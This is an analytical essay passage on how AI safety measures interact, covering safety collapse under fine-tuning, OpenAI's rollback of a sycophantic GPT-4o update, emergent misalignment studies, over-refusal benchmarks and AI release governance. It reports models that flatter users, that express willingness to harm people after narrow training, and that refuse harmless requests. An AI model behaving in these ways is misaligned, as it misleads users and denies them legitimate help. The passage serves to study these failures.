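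Defenders of iterative deployment can reply that gradual progress also brings warnings and better tools. The formula at the start of this section shows how much a warning can help. With one random test for every table that changes, the score settles near 0.58. But if a developer starts at the best configuration and a warning always identifies the changed table, the developer can test that choice immediately and keep the score at about 0.66 with the same number of tests.

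Better tools help if they speed up checks as much as development speeds up. If new models arrive every six months at first and each interval is 10 per cent shorter than the last, then after seven reductions a check that always takes three months will take longer than the interval between models. If each check also becomes 10 per cent shorter, the developer never falls behind. DeepMind expects AI to do much of the safety research, which makes faster checks plausible for automated tests and the analysis of results. They are much less plausible when checking requires waiting for something to happen in the world, such as a social harm building up or a court interpreting a new law.

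The reply is therefore convincing for dangers that show early signs and that developers can test quickly, but it does little to answer the objection for dangers that stay hidden or take years to appear. For those, developers need better tools and more time, and they can get the time only by slowing down. The six-week delay that Anthropic announced in 2026 would cover half of one three-month round.

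## Do safety choices in real AI systems interact strongly?

Nobody has measured K for AI deployment. The evidence is one well-documented failure at OpenAI and a set of experiments, most on models far smaller than the ones companies deploy.

To read this evidence, suppose a developer can make two changes, A and B. Their interaction is

(effect of A and B together) − (effect of A alone) − (effect of B alone)

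If K = 0, this is always zero. But an interaction doesn't always create a trap. If A merely helps less once B is in place, a developer who changes one thing at a time will still find the best arrangement. With two choices, a search can get stuck only if each change alone makes things worse but both together help, as with the chatbot company's filter and verification scheme.

### The update that flattered users

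In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including new uses of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change had looked good when OpenAI tested it alone, but the company's early assessment was that the combination may have caused the flattery.

One change rewarded the model during training for answers that users gave a thumbs-up. These ratings are often useful, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

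OpenAI also tested the combined model. The automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt the behaviour was slightly off, but no test in the release process measured flattery. OpenAI released the model, and later called this the wrong decision.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see the problem, and that night it changed the model's system prompt, the standing instructions that come before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so many conversations could take place before even a quick reversal was complete.

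The episode may not be proof of interdependence. Suppose each of three changes adds 3 points to a flattery score, and users object only above 8. Any one or two of the changes would pass and all three together would fail, even though their effects simply add up. OpenAI's own explanation does involve interdependence, because the effect of the thumbs-up signal depended on how strong the main signal was. Distinguishing interdependence from effects that add up past a threshold would require training all eight combinations of the three changes and measuring flattery in each, and OpenAI gives no such comparison.

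The answer affects how to prevent a repeat. Testing each change for flattery would have predicted the total if the effects simply add up, but if they interact, only a test of the combination could have revealed the problem. OpenAI said it was adding flattery tests to its release process, which should help in both cases as long as it tests the finished model.

### Two safeguards in four combinations

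In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) ran the kind of comparison that is missing from OpenAI's account. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further for a particular job. They fine-tuned two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, on programming, German summaries and science questions, one after another. This material was harmless, but training on it raised the share of harmful requests that Mistral answered from 52 to 70 per cent, and the share that Llama answered from 6 to 38 per cent.

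They then tried two safeguards, both of which mix 500 extra examples into training. Exposure trains the model on supplied answers, which refuse harmful requests and help with harmless ones. Distillation uses the same examples but trains the model to respond as it did before fine-tuning. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered, averaged over three task orders.

| | Neither | Exposure | Distillation | Both |
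|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 69.6 | 1.0 | 46.7 | 7.1 |
| Llama | 38.3 | 1.2 | 4.9 | 1.4 |

The interaction is 29 percentage points for Mistral and 34 for Llama. Some of this interaction is unavoidable, because the separate improvements add up to more than 100 per cent of the original problem. A fairer comparison treats the safeguards as two independent filters, each letting through a fixed share of what reaches it. On that basis, using both should leave 0.7 per cent for Mistral and 0.2 per cent for Llama. The actual figures are several times higher, so the safeguards interfere with each other.

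On Mistral, distillation alone lowers the share of harmful requests the model answers by 23 percentage points, but adding it to exposure raises the share by 6. This makes sense because the original Mistral answered half of all harmful requests, and distillation teaches the model to keep doing so.

Despite these strong interactions, the table contains no trap. From any of the four arrangements, improvements made one change at a time lead to exposure alone, which is the best. But exposure also makes the models refuse many harmless requests. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured this with two sets of harmless requests that look suspicious, XSTest and a harder set from OR-Bench. The next table shows the sum of the percentage of harmless requests refused and the percentage of harmful requests answered, so lower is better.

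| | Neither | Exposure | Distillation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, XSTest | 72.4 | 29.0 | 54.6 | 24.4 |
| Mistral, OR-Bench | 73.5 | 67.4 | 64.8 | 67.6 |
| Llama, XSTest | 41.8 | 26.1 | 9.4 | 11.9 |
| Llama, OR-Bench | 49.4 | 78.4 | 79.8 | 73.7 |

The best arrangement now depends on the model and on which harmless requests the developer uses. The last row also contains a trap, because for a developer using both safeguards, dropping either one worsens the score but dropping both improves it. Few people would want that improvement, since Llama without safeguards answers 38 per cent of harmful requests, and giving both kinds of error equal weight is arbitrary. Still, the same trained models have a trap on one reasonable-looking score and none on another, so whether a landscape is rugged depends on the score used.

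The order of training also mattered, unlike in the NK model, where a configuration has the same score however the searcher reached it. Without safeguards, Llama answered 20 to 52 per cent of harmful requests after training on the same three tasks, depending on their order. Training on science questions added 5 percentage points when it came first, but 13 or 22 when it came last. With both safeguards, Llama answered only 0.8 to 2.1 per cent across all six orders, which suggests that a good safeguard can make the other choices matter less.

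Safeguards can also stop working when something else changes. *Alignment Backfire* (2026), a study of groups of AI agents in 16 languages, reports that safety interventions had opposite effects in different languages. In the full data, the harm rose roughly in proportion to the amount of alignment, rather than jumping at a threshold as the pilot data had suggested.

### A safe region with steep edges

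The best evidence of cliffs comes from experiments that alter a model's weights directly. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) took four open models with 7 or 8 billion weights and moved the weights in random directions, a little further each time. At each step, they gave the model 80 harmful requests and counted how many it failed to refuse. Within a certain distance, a region they call a "safety basin", the altered models were about as safe as the original. Beyond it, safety collapsed almost at once, while general ability declined gradually.

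Fine-tuning can quickly move a model out of its basin. Llama 2 originally failed to refuse 0.2 per cent of a set of 520 harmful requests. After training on ten harmful examples, it failed to refuse 85 per cent, and after 100 examples, 95 per cent. But the effect of the harmful examples depended almost entirely on what accompanied them. When Peng and colleagues mixed 100 safe examples with the 100 harmful ones, the figure stayed at 0.2 per cent.

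They also exchanged system prompts between models and gave each model a safety score out of 100, averaged over randomly altered copies. Llama 2's prompt, which stresses safety, raised one version of Mistral's score from 74 to 86 but lowered the next version's from 82 to 74. A developer therefore can't assume that a safeguard that helped the old model will help its replacement.

A basin is a problem for methods like SafeOpt, which rely on a limit L on how much one change can lower the score. Tests inside the basin suggest that L is small, but that estimate is far too low at the edge. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) argues that a single large update can take a model over the edge, while many small ones might keep it inside. This works only if the small updates don't keep moving the model in the same direction. *AsFT* (2025) found that the basin is much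 narrower in the direction of harmful training than in the direction of alignment training.

For smaller changes, the ground seems to slope gently. People who run models on phones and laptops often round each weight to one of sixteen values, which saves memory. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested what this does to three small models:

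- Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45 per cent of a set of manipulative harmful requests before rounding and 35 per cent afterwards. It also refused more harmless requests.
- Qwen2.5-3B became more likely to continue a harmful answer that the experimenter had begun for it, with the rate rising from 18 to 24 per cent.
- Qwen3-4B showed no significant change.

Kaya then scaled the rounding error up and down. Half the error lowered Llama's compliance by 5.8 points, slightly more than half of the 10.3-point drop from the full error. Behaviour changed almost in proportion to the error as Kaya varied it from reversed to doubled. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect on average. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) also found that rounding and random noise made another Llama model less safe, and that stronger disturbances did more damage.

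These findings don't rule out a steep edge further away, because Peng and colleagues moved the weights by only up to about half their overall size. An average can also hide abrupt changes. In Kaya's study, even a much finer rounding, which had no clear effect on the overall rates, changed the verdict on up to 10 per cent of individual requests, with about as many answers becoming harmless as harmful.

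Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, offer a theory of how a smooth process can look like a cliff. It has three steps:

1. Safety depends mainly on a few directions in the space of possible weights. Training on an unrelated task starts out at right angles to them, so it does almost no harm.
2. The path then bends towards those directions. The distance travelled along them grows with the square of the training time, t².
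3. The damage grows with the square of that distance, and therefore with t⁴.

If the damage is 1 point after 100 training steps, it will be 16 points after 200 and 81 after 300. A developer who checked at step 100 and assumed the damage grew at a constant rate would expect 3 points by step 300. The result is a lower bound for early training under particular conditions, so it doesn't show that every model will fail this way. But it explains why accurate measurements of small damage might give little warning.

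### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it also misbehaved on unrelated questions, for example by expressing a willingness to harm people. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that it didn't happen when the training data presented the insecure code as educational, so the effect of the code depended on the apparent reason for writing it.

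If interdependence were very high, one narrow lesson would alter behaviour almost everywhere. Later work suggests that such broad changes are less common than they first seemed. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and twelve open models, using 240 test prompts instead of the original eight. GPT-4o misbehaved again, but only two of the open models misbehaved in both training runs. Those two models each had more than 200 billion weights, and across all the models the effect increased with size. Interactions that are weak in a small model could therefore be strong in a large one, which is a reason for caution about the other experiments in this section.

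Schreiber and Goldstein also tested copies of the models saved during training. One run of DeepSeek-V3.1 showed no clear misalignment up to step 8 of 40, when it had learned 93 per cent of the task. Its behaviour then got sharply worse. In five of the seven runs with misalignment, stopping early avoided the problem while keeping at least 90 per cent of what the model had learned. Frequent checks can therefore catch some cliffs in time. But all twelve models trained on reckless medical advice became misaligned, and no early stopping point avoided this while keeping at least 90 per cent of the task performance.

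Some of the apparent ruggedness may come from the tests. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that seemingly minor features of the training data had large effects. Differences in answer length largely explained why a few good examples appeared to fix a misaligned model almost at once. The paper also found no reproducible sudden change inside the models that predicted when misalignment would start. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that measured misalignment can shift substantially when different judges score the same answers.

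In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for something close to a trap by varying the learning schedule of one narrow fine-tuning task to see whether the model could learn it equally well and end up better behaved. They found no clear case of this, which is mild evidence against traps in this kind of training, though a search with one task could easily miss them.

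Attempts to repair these models have also had mixed results. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reviews several. Three methods reduced misbehaviour but made some of it appear only in response to particular triggers, including harmless prompts. Another method, tested in a different setting, made two of six models more likely to comply with requests for the behaviour it was meant to prevent.

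Training a model in one good behaviour can also improve others. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people about ethical dilemmas, and the models' own misbehaviour in a test with fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. By contrast, training on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. If many kinds of training carried over as the advice training did, the landscape would have a general slope that helps a search that changes one thing at a time.

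Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change it only in narrow contexts. This is a different problem from ruggedness. A change that affects only one context won't disrupt behavior in the others, so a developer can make such changes one at a time, but a model used by millions of people needs a great many of them.

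### Where the NK model fits badly

These experiments make K = 0 implausible for AI safety. They provide much stronger evidence for cliffs than for traps, because strong interactions and reversals are common but a convincing local peak is hard to find. The standard NK model shows nearly the opposite pattern, with many local peaks and a limit on how far one change can lower the score.

The model's random contributions also understate what developers can know. Valente objects in *Pseudo-NK* that researchers cannot build in what they already know about which interactions are strong or where the peaks are. On Mistral, for example, anyone who knew how often the original model answered harmful requests could have predicted that distillation would weaken exposure. If contributions were random, this would have been a surprise. Averages over thousands of simulated landscapes are also a poor guide for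 a single developer, who has only one landscape and may know a lot about part of it.

Treating every choice as a switch may also make the model show obstacles that don't exist. Suppose a developer describes four levels of public access with two switches, as 00, 01, 10 and 11. Going from the second level to the third is one small step in practice, but it flips both switches. Interdependence is also all or nothing in the NK model, where one choice either affects another's contribution or doesn't. Valente proposes a version with numerical settings and adjustable degrees of interaction, which would suit Kaya's gradual changes better.

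A single score hides conflicts between goals, as the tests with harmless requests showed. It can also hide damage to another safeguard, as when Google's accidental penalty made a model's written reasoning less useful for monitoring.

Finally, the list of choices in the model is fixed, while engineers keep inventing new safeguards. Each invention gives a stuck developer another neighbour to try. On a fully random landscape, a local peak among N choices remains a peak after m new ones with probability

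(N + 1)/(N + 1 + m)

With twenty choices, 21 random inventions would give the developer an even chance of escaping the trap. Inventions that engineers design for the problem should do better than random ones, so the developer may be stuck only until someone thinks of a suitable one.

### An NK model of AI governance

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, applies NK simulations to AI policy, but to a different question. The searcher is an AI agent trying to gain capabilities. Each of 100 choices stands for a hypothesis that the agent can test, and intelligence is the probability β that it picks the most useful test available. Otherwise it picks at random. If a share r of the available tests would help, the chance of picking a useful one is

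β + (1 − β) × r

An agent with β = 0.9 can therefore be at most nine times as fast as one with β = 0.1. In a simulated digital setting, the first agent finished in 10.5 units of time and the second in 90.3. When ten important steps required slow authorisation, they took 51.5 and 146. Luuk concludes that governments and companies should concentrate on limiting what AI systems can do and know, and notes that authorisation slows an intelligent agent disproportionately. The more intelligent agent's time did increase by a larger factor, but the less intelligent agent lost more time, about 56 units compared with 41.

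These results are weak evidence about whether a developer will get stuck. The score measures the AI's capabilities, so a local peak would protect people by stopping the agent, whereas a developer stuck on a local peak would miss better safeguards. Luuk also chose the values of K (2, 4 and 6) to represent different settings rather than measuring them. The most rugged setting also had the slowest tests, so it's hard to separate the effect of ruggedness from the effect of slow testing. All the agents reached about the same final score and differed in how fast they got there.

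### Measuring how rugged the landscape is

A developer could learn much more by testing every combination of a modest number of safeguards. Eight safeguards, each either on or off, give 256 configurations. The developer could test them all with the same kinds of attacks and harmless requests, and report each result separately before combining any into a score. Papkou and colleagues took this approach with a bacterial gene, on a much larger scale.

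The correlation between neighbouring scores, ρ, would give a rough value for K. In the NK model, one flip leaves about N − K − 1 of the N contributions unchanged, so

ρ = 1 − (K + 1)/N

and K = N × (1 − ρ) − 1. If neighbouring scores had a correlation of 0.75 with eight safeguards, the landscape would be about as rugged as an NK landscape with K = 1. Measurement error lowers the correlation and makes K look too high, so the developer would have to test some configurations more than once.

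The bacterial landscape showed that a rugged landscape can still be easy to climb, so the developer should also simulate one-change searches from all 256 configurations and see where they end. With every score known, the developer could calculate the navigational ruggedness R, how often a safeguard that helps in one arrangement hurts in another, and the size of the worst single drop.

Comparing only four configurations gives an imprecise answer. If about 5 per cent of 1,000 attacks succeed against each one, chance could easily produce an apparent interaction of 2 or 3 percentage points. With all 256 configurations, the developer can average the interaction between any two safeguards over 64 such comparisons, which cuts the error to an eighth. A well-chosen set of 64 configurations is enough to estimate every pairwise interaction if interactions among three or more safeguards are negligible,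 but it wouldn't reveal all the local peaks.

Filters, system prompts and access rules are fairly easy to test in this way, because the developer can switch them on and off without retraining the model. Testing training choices takes much more computing. Schreiber and Goldstein found that repeated runs of the same training can give different results, so testing every combination of eight on-or-off choices three times would require 768 trained models. That would be practical only with small models, and developers would then have to check a few of the strongest interactions in a large one.

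The experiment would also have to include people who adapt their attacks to each configuration, since a fixed list of attacks could make a weak combination look safe. The developer should repeat at least part of the experiment after a major upgrade. If the same safeguards helped and hindered each other in the new model, results from the old one would be a useful guide to the next release. But the developer would have to test the combinations again for each new model if the pattern changed, as it did when Llama 2's prompt helped one version of Mistral and harmed the next.

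## Which release policies reduce these risks?

A developer can make traps and cliffs less likely without knowing exactly how its safeguards interact. Some measures change the system so that each choice affects fewer other choices. Others change where the developer searches or how far each release can go. All of them take time, cost money or reduce performance, and much of the evidence for them comes from simulated organisations rather than AI companies.

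### Making choices less dependent on one another

Levinthal and Warglien (1999), in *Landscape design*, argue that designers can often reshape the landscape, which most simulated searchers have to accept as it is. Managers do this when they decide whose work depends on whose, or what to reward. *The Uneasy Organizational Matching* describes a firm's strategy and incentives as an artificial landscape that its staff climb for a higher payoff. Levinthal and Warglien find that reducing interdependence makes a design more robust, because people who make only local improvements then behave more predictably.

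An AI developer can do the same by choosing safeguards that work whatever else changes. If an agent has no access to a payment system, it can't spend money there, however its training turned out. In *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, Gutfraind and Bier (2025) propose borrowing such methods from other kinds of engineering, drawing on a catalogue of more than 100 strategies. Firebreaks, for example, are gaps that stop a failure from spreading, such as a gap between users and sensitive data. A fail-safe design puts the system into a safe state, such as waiting for a person, when something unusual happens. In a review of the catalogue for one AI system, 15 per cent of the strategies were judged highly promising and new to the project, but this is not evidence that they reduced failures.

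In the NK model, lower interdependence helps with both traps and cliffs, because it leaves fewer peaks to get stuck on and limits how far a single change can lower the score. The best possible configuration usually scores lower too, but a developer who can only take small steps loses little, because changing one thing at a time would rarely find the best configuration on a very rugged landscape. Developers can lose more in practice when reducing interdependence means removing a capability that users need, such as the ability to make payments in a shopping agent.

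### Dividing the work in the right places

Developers can't remove every interaction, so how they divide the work also matters. A module is a group of choices that affect one another strongly and the rest of the system weakly. *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems* (Ethiraj and Levinthal, 2004) simulates designers who have to guess where the modules are. The simulated system has 30 choices in five real modules of six choices each, with a few links between modules. In each period, every design team tries one change and keeps it if the team's own part improves.

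Five teams, one for each real module, reached an average score of 0.680 after 100 periods. A single team in charge of all the modules reached 0.663, mainly because it tried one change per period while the five teams tried five between them. The single team reached 0.685 when given 1,000 periods. Thirty teams with one choice each stayed between 0.565 and 0.575, because each team's improvements kept disrupting the others' results. Three or six teams did about as well as five, so a slightly wrong division did little harm.

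Dividing a system too little therefore mostly slows progress, while dividing it too much can prevent progress altogether. Ethiraj and Levinthal advise designers to keep more of the system together when they are unsure how far to divide it. In their simulations, the opposite advice held when firms improved only by copying modules from one another, without making small changes of their own, but the two researchers think this rarely happens.

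A real example is Intel's Itanium chip project, which had as many as 500 engineers and other specialists. Separate groups designed the parts, and when the team first fitted them together in 1996, the chip was too big to manufacture economically. Later, small changes that sped up signals in one part disrupted the timing in others, so the engineers working on those other parts had to redo their designs.

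The chatbot company should likewise give its filter and its verification scheme to one team, because each affects how useful the other is. Separate teams would work faster and have clearer targets, but neither team's data would show the combined effect.

### Adding choices in stages

Even a single team has to decide how much to work on at once. In *Dealing with Complexity*, Baumann and Siggelkow compare teams that search over all the choices from the start with teams that begin with a few and add the rest later. Team New Zealand used the second approach to design a yacht for the America's Cup. It concentrated on the hull first, with only simple versions of the keel, and left the mast and sails until later.

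The simulation uses eight fully interdependent choices and 10,000 landscapes. A team first changes only the choices in its starting set and judges each change only by those choices' contributions. When it can't improve them further, it adds more choices and continues. By the end, every team judges changes by the total score. The table gives final scores as a share of the best possible score.

| Choices added at each stage | Average final score |
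|---|---|
| All eight at once | 0.860 |
| One, one, one, then five | 0.864 |
| Five, then one, one, one | 0.875 |
| One at a time | 0.876 |

The gain comes from judging changes narrowly at the start. A team that ignores some contributions will accept changes that lower the total score, which can move it off a poor peak. Teams gained nothing if they added choices gradually but always judged changes by the total score. Those that never stopped judging one choice at a time did much worse than teams that considered everything from the start.

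Adding choices one at a time raised the chance of finding the best configuration only modestly, from 5.4 per cent with an ordinary search to 7.0 per cent, and it took about 51 tests instead of 13. Three ordinary searches from different random starts would need only about 40 tests, and at least one would find the best configuration roughly 15 per cent of the time. Adding choices gradually looks better if tests that measure fewer contributions count for less. It then needed only 17 per cent more measurement than a single ordinary search.

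The order matters more when some choices affect many others. Baumann and Siggelkow found that teams should settle those choices first and the ones that depend on many others last. An AI developer would therefore decide early whether outsiders can ever download the weights, and might decide late how strict to make a filter, because that depends on how the model behaves. Considering every choice at once was best when there was time for only ten tests, but with 50 or more, it was best to start with four choices and add the rest one by one.

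This method differs from staged release, in which the number of users grows. The simulation provides no evidence about staged release, and it assumes that teams can test every change without error and without using any resources. Because the method works by accepting changes that make the whole system worse for a while, developers should use it only in a test environment.

### Choosing where to start

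A good starting point can improve results more than a well-chosen order of steps. In Baumann and Siggelkow's simulation, teams that considered everything at once ended with a score of 0.852 if they started in the worst quarter of configurations and 0.877 if they started in the best.

Gavetti and Levinthal (2000), in *Looking forward and looking backward*, studied one way to find such a starting point. Their simulated decision makers have a simplified map of the landscape that includes only some of the choices, so each point on the map stands for many full configurations. The decision makers pick the best point on the map, then improve the full configuration by trial and error. Gavetti and Levinthal found that even a crude map was a powerful guide at the start.

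For example, the chatbot company's service scores, as before, 0.60 with neither measure, 0.55 with verification alone, 0.30 with the filter alone and 0.80 with both. Suppose the company's map shows only verification and averages over the two filter settings. The average score is then 0.675 with verification and 0.45 without it, so the company starts with verification. Adding the filter then raises the score from 0.55 to 0.80.

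A simplified map helps only if it includes the right choices. On a map that showed only the filter, having the filter would score 0.55 and not having it 0.575, so the company would leave the filter out and could stay stuck at 0.60.

AI developers can try large redesigns on a small model or simulated users, including combinations of changes that have worked elsewhere, and save small tests on real users for the most promising ones. Gutfraind and Bier note that iterative software development normally assumes regular releases to users. They suggest that more dangerous AI may need a planned series of prototypes before release, as is already common in robotics. However, the test environment may leave something out, as OpenAI found in July 2026 when a model built for long tasks failed in ways its tests hadn't covered.

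### Limiting each release

Once a system reaches real users, a developer can limit the damage in three main ways.

**Keeping the ability to go back** to an earlier model limits how much harm continues after someone discovers a fault. The developer needs to keep the weights private, keep the old version ready to run and practise switching back. This requires paying for extra computing, and customers may value a service less if it could disappear. The developer should also tell early customers that it may withdraw the model, and do so before they build their businesses around it. Going back cannot recover stolen weights or undo harm that has already happened.

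**Limiting the size of each step.** Unlike SafeOpt, AI developers can't calculate a step that is guaranteed to be safe, but they can limit how many people a bad change reaches. The number of users also affects which faults developers are likely to see. A developer needs about 30,000 users for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case of a fault that affects one user in 10,000. With 1,000 users, the chance is about 10 per cent.

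Smaller steps take longer. Suppose a service starts with 1,000 users, ends with 500 million and waits two weeks at each stage. If each stage is ten times as big as the last, it reaches everyone after 12 weeks. If each stage is only twice as big, it takes 38 weeks, but a fault missed at one stage reaches far fewer additional people at the next.

A developer can reduce these risks by setting stopping rules before testing begins. Otherwise, a company that has spent a lot of money on a model will be tempted to keep retesting it until it passes. Suppose an inadequate model has a 20 per cent chance of passing a noisy safety test. If the developer tests it up to five times, making only trivial changes between tests, it has a 67 per cent chance of passing at least once. A rule can prevent this by fixing the number of attempts as well as the pass mark. It should also specify who decides and what happens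 after a failure. However, a fixed rule will sometimes stop a harmless system, and it may miss a danger that nobody knew about when the rule was written.

### What Anthropic did in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with much better hacking skills than its predecessors. The company gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was less clear.

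On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, according to the company's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026).

This release combined two of the measures above. Restricting access reduced the number of people who could misuse the model and gave defenders about two months' head start. Organisations outside the programme got no head start, although they benefited if they used software that a member had fixed. The fallback to a weaker model is a kind of fail-safe design because it sends risky requests to a system that can do less harm, but it works only if the safeguards recognise those requests as risky.

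Anthropic's six-week delay in November came earlier in the process. The company moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. No incident prompted the delay, according to a passage by Dario Amodei quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

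Protecting the weights before training a more dangerous model makes sense, because nobody can reverse a theft. The delay did less to slow AI as a whole. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7 per cent of its length. Amodei calls the delay very substantial, but he is measuring what Anthropic gives up in a race between companies. Both assessments can be right, since Anthropic is continuing smaller experiments and its rivals can keep training.

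Anthropic also began experimenting with a waiting period. For the first 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future AI more capable. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems at an increasing pace. Olle Häggström, a critic of the AI race, thinks this is far too little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h, and Amodei's offer to slowing down to 85.

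Häggström imagines six more generations of models before AI becomes extremely powerful. A 14-day wait for each would add at most 84 days. Amodei wants the law to require waits of 60 to 90 days, according to a Reuters report relayed by newsletter writer Michael Parekh in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026). Those would add about 12 to 18 months in total. Whether the extra time helps depends on what people learn during it.

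Anthropic also has a more general stopping rule. Amodei writes that he thinks safe AI is possible and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This rule is weak because it doesn't specify what evidence would change the company's view.

The company rejects a full pause partly because it doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

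Lifland and Amodei do agree that no company can solve the problem alone. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which says that each company and country faces intense pressure not to slow down by itself. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together.

### Approval first, or release first and review later?

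Governments can control releases in two main ways. They can require a developer to get approval from an outside body before the public gets access to a model. Or they can allow conditional release, where the developer releases the model under conditions such as limited access and close monitoring, and a later review determines whether to widen access or withdraw the model.

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* supports mandatory testing before release. Supporters of pre-release approval argue that reviewing a model after release is useless if its first failure is irreversible. A rule that applies to every company also removes the advantage of cutting tests to get ahead of rivals. A regulator may also find it easier to refuse a model that nobody uses yet than to withdraw one that millions depend on.

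Supporters of conditional release reply that real use reveals problems that tests miss, as it did with GPT-3. Requiring approval also delays the benefits, including better defences against hackers, and may protect large companies from competitors that can't afford the process. Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, or shaping the rules to suit itself, because it supports regulation.

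Governments can sometimes withdraw a model after release if the developer hosts it. In June 2026 the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's, according to Parekh (2026) in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*.

This example shows when each side's argument applies. Suppose a model brings 1 unit of benefit a month when everyone can use it, and there is a 10 per cent chance that it has a serious fault. A three-month review before release catches 60 per cent of such faults, and monitoring catches the rest two months after release. An ordinary fault does 50 units of harm a month if everyone uses the model, and proportionally less with fewer users. A catastrophic fault does 1,000 units of harm once, soon after release, however few people have access. Each figure in the table is the benefit lost through delay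 plus the expected harm, so lower is better.

| Policy | If the fault is ordinary | If the fault is catastrophic |
|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone at once | 10 | 100 |
| Release to a tenth of users for two months, then everyone | 2.8 | 101.8 |
| Approval, then everyone | 7 | 43 |
| Approval, then a tenth of users, then everyone | 5.2 | 44.8 |

A limited release works best for ordinary faults because it finds them while they can do little harm, but with catastrophic faults it only adds delay, and all the reduction in harm comes from the review before release. Whether that review is worthwhile depends heavily on how likely a catastrophic fault is. If the chance were 0.1 per cent instead of 10 per cent, the review would prevent only 0.6 units of expected harm and lose 3 units of benefits. Much of the disagreement about approval is therefore about this probability, which neither side can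 measure directly.

The review must also be able to find the fault. If a government's tests can't detect a kind of danger, requiring approval delays release without making that danger less likely, and it can give the public false confidence.

Neither policy covers the period before a model's release, when someone could steal its weights or the company could use it to build a stronger one. This is why Amodei's proposals for legislation include limits on the speed of AI research as well as tests and audits. He also proposes embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has begun working with some. They can see problems that a review of the finished model would miss, but the company still decides how to respond unless the evaluators can delay a project.
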